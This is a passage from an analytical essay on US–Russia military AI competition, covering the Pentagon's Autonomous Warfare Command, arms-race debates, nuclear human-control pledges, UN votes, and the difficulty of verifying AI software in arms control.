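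American policy documents support that impression. In 2014 Chuck Hagel named Russia and China together as competitors trying to close the technology gap. The first Trump administration's 2020 strategy for emerging technologies also named both, but it described China as seeking world leadership and Russia as pursuing a narrower, government-led effort on military and dual-use technology. Under Biden the emphasis shifted further towards China. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, urged the United States to embrace competition with Beijing.

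Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, conclude that Washington's efforts to turn new technologies into weapons are aimed primarily at China. Europe worries more about Russia, but by their account the United States spends several times as much on emerging technology each year as all of Europe.

NATO's June 2022 strategic concept called Russia "the most significant and direct threat" to the allies' security and promised more investment in emerging technologies. The invasion of Ukraine four months earlier was reason enough for that view, even without Russian AI. It gave the allies a general reason to arm, and AI was one of the things they decided to buy.

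Herzog and Kunertova's article also shows how a Russian statement can change as Westerners repeat it. They write that, according to Putin, the country that wins "the AI race" will rule the world. Putin, who was speaking to schoolchildren, talked about a leader but didn't mention a race. Their paraphrase is close to his words, but it sounds more like a plan.

They also write that the Russian military is actively using machine learning and autonomous systems in nuclear command. Jack Shanahan, the general who rejected an American "dead hand" in 2019, wrote in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because a neural network that predicts when a missile part will fail can count as AI in the nuclear forces even though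 it has no part in launch decisions. Shanahan adds that even the perception that a state is giving AI a role in nuclear command could be destabilising. An imprecise claim about Russian nuclear AI could therefore do some harm even if it is wrong.

Because the United States is focused on China, it would probably continue developing military AI even if Russia stopped. Russia would then get the payoff of 0 for holding back alone, when it could have had 2 by arming. Russian planners can reason this way without believing that the United States is arming against them. They need only believe that American weapons built for a war with China would also work against Russia, which is usually true.

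### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's largest recent decision on autonomous weapons is a better test of whether each side's reactions drive the other's. On 30 September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, will lead it. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it will have some of the powers of a separate armed service and is meant to help all the existing services adopt drones and robots faster.

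Hegseth justified the command by citing advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He also argued that the lesson from Ukraine was less about any type of drone than about having a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Vincent describes more ordinary problems too, including bottlenecks in buying cheap drones and unidentified drones over American bases. She quotes no one blaming a Russian or Chinese AI programme.

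Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the Pentagon had asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, though Congress may approve less. The request, which Xinhua attributed to the *Wall Street Journal*, was about three times what the Pentagon had been spending.

Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command like this needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers, so a weaker version could still go ahead.

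The memo also gives the command the task of "winning the cost exchange". If an opponent sends 1,000 drones that cost $30,000 each, the attack costs $30 million. A defender who shoots down each one with a $1 million missile spends $1 billion. A defender who uses two $15,000 interceptor drones against each attacking drone spends $30 million, the same as the attacker.

Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in armour. The comparison is odd because the United States has the world's richest armed forces. Russian military writers also often describe AI as a cheap way for a weaker side to beat a stronger one, so both countries seem to portray themselves as the weaker side.

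The command is partly a response to Russia. On 5 November the Russian tabloid Life.ru relayed a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the scale of drone use by Russia and Ukraine had caught the United States off guard. Life.ru played up the story with a headline describing the Pentagon as "in shock", but Michael's remark fits Hegseth's reasons for the command.

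Russia seems to have built most of its drones because Ukrainian jamming cut its radio links. This doesn't quite fit the security dilemma, in which Russia would have built them out of fear of American AI. The Americans then learned from Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones, so the Russian and American armies are both copying what works in the same war. The next round may fit the theory better, because Russian planners now have to consider an American command devoted entirely to autonomous warfare.

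Vesti, on Russian state television, reported the announcement the next morning and said the command would begin full operation in October 2027. The Pentagon's memo mentions only an initial capability. This small and probably unintentional error makes the command look more advanced than it will be. Vesti also reported Hegseth's admission that the plan would probably meet resistance inside the Pentagon, so its account was not simply alarmist. Two months later, any Russian response would still be in classified plans.

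Russian experts notice American plans quickly. In January 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, announced an AI strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects", among them drone swarms and AI agents for managing battles. Kozyulin's slides described the agents by April. Building a Russian equivalent would take years. An American programme may therefore alarm Moscow long before Russia can respond, and by then the Americans may have changed or cancelled it.

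### Is it an arms race?

Kozyulin calls this competition a new arms race, and his main evidence is American military spending. Others rely more on how governments behave. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that the pursuit of military AI is speeding up the modernisation of armed forces and intensifying the security dilemma, because each side fears falling behind. If this fear drives the race, official statements are good evidence of it. Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI* quotes the defence secretary saying that the United States "must win the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy".

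Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used a stricter definition, which requires unusually fast growth in military spending on both sides, with each side's growth driven by the other's. He thought AI did not meet it because armed forces were spending only a small part of their budgets on AI. He also compared AI to general technologies such as electricity, which countries adopt for many reasons. Nadibaidze makes a different objection, that talk of a race hides Russia's domestic motives.

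Scharre's point about spending is now less convincing, at least for drones. Tripling spending to $74 billion, as requested, would be unusually fast growth, and the war has greatly increased Russia's drone production. His point about causes remains more convincing. Russia is arming mainly to fight Ukraine, while the United States is drawing lessons from that war and preparing for China. If each would have done much the same without the other, they are building up at the same time but not racing each other.

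An arms race in AI as a whole is harder to judge because nobody can say how much either country spends on it, since the same data centre may serve both a bank and an intelligence agency. The Russian government cut its overall AI funding plan in 2022, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

Scharre warned that the competition could become a race to the bottom on safety, in which each side tests its systems less because it fears the other will field something first. Belousov's remark that the threat from drones changes every two or three months shows how testing could shrink. Software that spends a year in testing would arrive four to six changes too late. An officer can cut the tests to two months for this reason without considering what the Americans are doing.

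Calling the competition a race may also help make it one. When an American defence secretary says his country must win, a Russian analyst has reason to think the Americans expect to gain more by getting ahead alone. In the game, the score for that gain moves from 3 towards 5, where promises of restraint are worth little.

### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Promises are most believable when leaders would gain least by breaking them, so nuclear launch is a good place to start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders want to avoid limiting their own options in a crisis, so they already have a reason to keep the launch decision for themselves.

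Shanahan's article describes the main pledges on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised, in a paper that did not mention AI, to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in such decisions. A draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the final version dropped every reference to nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed the declaration, but Russia has not.

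Russia has made no publicly known formal pledge like the one of 2022, but its officials say much the same in speeches. Karakaev insists that a person must give the launch order, and Putin praised Petrov's judgement as recently as October 2026. Moscow may dislike signing a Western text. It may also want to avoid questions about Perimeter, since uncertainty about such a system can help a government that fears a decapitation attack.

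A Russian signature on a commitment to human control would help, but only to a limited extent. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement among states on keeping human control but little clarity about which actions it covers. When there are only eight minutes to decide, it matters considerably whether control means "human in the loop", which usually means that a machine must wait for a person's approval, or "human on the loop", which means that it acts unless a person stops it.

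Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software used in technical command systems. The American definition covers everything from watching for an attack to directing the forces. It includes early-warning satellites, which the Chinese definition perhaps does not, so the two governments could interpret their commitments differently even if they signed the same text.

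Russian and American strategists may not mean the same thing by deterrence either, which is Zatsepina's main concern. For example, Russian officers might intend a limited strike as a warning that would end a war, but American software built on American assumptions could classify it as the start of a general attack. People would still be in control on both sides, but they would understand the situation differently.

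### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico turned the idea of human control into a UN resolution in autumn 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) reaffirms that only eliminating nuclear weapons can fully guarantee against their use. Until then, it demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

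Russia voted against the resolution both in committee and in the General Assembly. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records a committee vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

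Three of those countries had promised in 2022 to do much of what the resolution demands. They may have opposed it because it is broader than their pledge, which covers only actions critical to a nuclear decision. The resolution covers the whole command system, so it could apply to software that only schedules repairs. Nuclear states also tend to resist texts that begin by calling for the elimination of their weapons. Russia may have had the same reasons, so its vote, like those of Britain and France, is weak evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch.

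China did not vote against the General Assembly resolution. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, says the vote created an important platform for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, stresses the limits that rivalry and uneven commitments impose. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and most nuclear powers have rejected this one or declined to support it, so it will not change their equipment by itself.

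A broader resolution on military AI divided countries differently. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but joined Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea in opposing this one, the Arms Control Association reports. American diplomats said it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States and Russia were also on the same side in Geneva in November 2026, where their opposition led to a weak agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

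Russia supports some international rules on AI. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, Kommersant reported. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said it was backed by countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations. The text excludes military uses, so Moscow is seeking rules for civilian AI, where it fears American companies, while keeping its own military options open.

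### Contacts and notifications

Military officers can reduce some dangers without agreeing on what AI is. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of near-collisions between their ships and aircraft. It set rules for manoeuvring close to one another and set up regular meetings for the two navies to discuss what had gone wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a similar "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", in which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

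Suppose a Russian reconnaissance drone loses its link over the Baltic, takes the wrong route home and enters Estonian airspace. Under such an agreement, a Russian duty officer would call his NATO counterpart within minutes, identify the drone as unarmed and say how much fuel it had left. NATO could then follow it or shoot it down without treating it as the start of an attack. At the next meeting, the two sides would compare their records. Russia could lie on the call to cover a real mission. But lying would have some consequences for officers who have to meet again next year, and a series of claimed accidents would soon look deliberate.

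Moscow has become more willing to talk. In January 2024 Lavrov rejected an American proposal to resume nuclear arms control talks while the United States was arming Ukraine. In February 2026, as New START expired, the American military announced that the two countries would restore high-level military contacts, which they had suspended in 2021. No known agreement puts AI on the agenda, but the officers could discuss it.

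Advance notice is a simpler measure. Under a 1988 agreement, Russia and the United States notify each other at least 24 hours before testing a long-range ballistic missile, so that the launch isn't mistaken for an attack. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notifications required by New START, but it said it would keep to the 1988 agreement and has not publicly withdrawn from it. This is encouraging because it suggests that Moscow will accept a modest measure that also protects Russia, even during a war.

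No similar agreement covers AI. Such an agreement could require countries to give notice of exercises in which large groups of autonomous drones fly near a border, or of serious failures in weapons that choose their own targets. Russia, which considers new rules on military AI premature, has not accepted either idea. Armies would find it much harder to report a failure than an exercise, because an opponent would learn which weapon had stopped working.

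Su and colleagues recommend starting with small, easily achievable goals. They suggest that nuclear states identify the features of AI that each finds destabilising. A Russian list would presumably include software that tracks mobile missiles. Washington is unlikely to give up such software, but it could at least learn which of its programmes frighten Moscow most. They also suggest using summits on responsible military AI as a forum. The Dutch organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, in 2023, so Russia would need another way to join the discussion.

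### Why software is hard to inspect

Notifications and pledges would be more useful if someone could verify them. In the two-state game, an unverifiable promise barely changes *p*, because a state that plans to cheat will make the promise as readily as one that plans to keep it.

Inspectors are good at counting large objects. Under New START, they could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it, and satellites could detect new silos under construction. But two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software requires an operator to approve each target.

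Suppose Russia has promised that none of its 1,000 drones of one type will choose their own targets, but has secretly installed autonomous software on 50. An inspector who checks 20 at random has an almost two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 50, which might be enough to deter cheating. But if crews can replace the software in ten minutes, they can remove it before the inspection and reinstall it afterward, so all 1,000 drones will pass.

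Inspectors could check software for changes by using a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file with a standard formula. Altering even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Russia could give the Americans the hash of its approved software without showing them the software. If the inspectors calculated the same hash on a later visit, they would know that nobody had altered that copy, but not whether there was another copy elsewhere or whether the computer was reporting the right file.

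Inspectors also can't tell from a hash what the software does. They would have to read or test it to find out. Reading helps less with neural networks, because they are hard to interpret. Tests can show how a system behaves in the situations the inspectors thought of. Russia would have a good reason to refuse both, because an American who knows how its recognition software works can design decoys to fool it. The Pentagon would refuse for the same reason.

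Nuclear command systems are even harder to inspect. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary networks and sensors feed into them. An inspector could examine every one of those systems and still miss an AI model in an intelligence office that selects the satellite pictures analysts see.

The people and switches that control a launch would be easier to inspect than software. Each side could show the other that a launch order still needs two officers and that a machine cannot send one without them. Neither country has offered such a demonstration for its current systems, and it would not cover the warning software that tells those officers whether an attack is under way.
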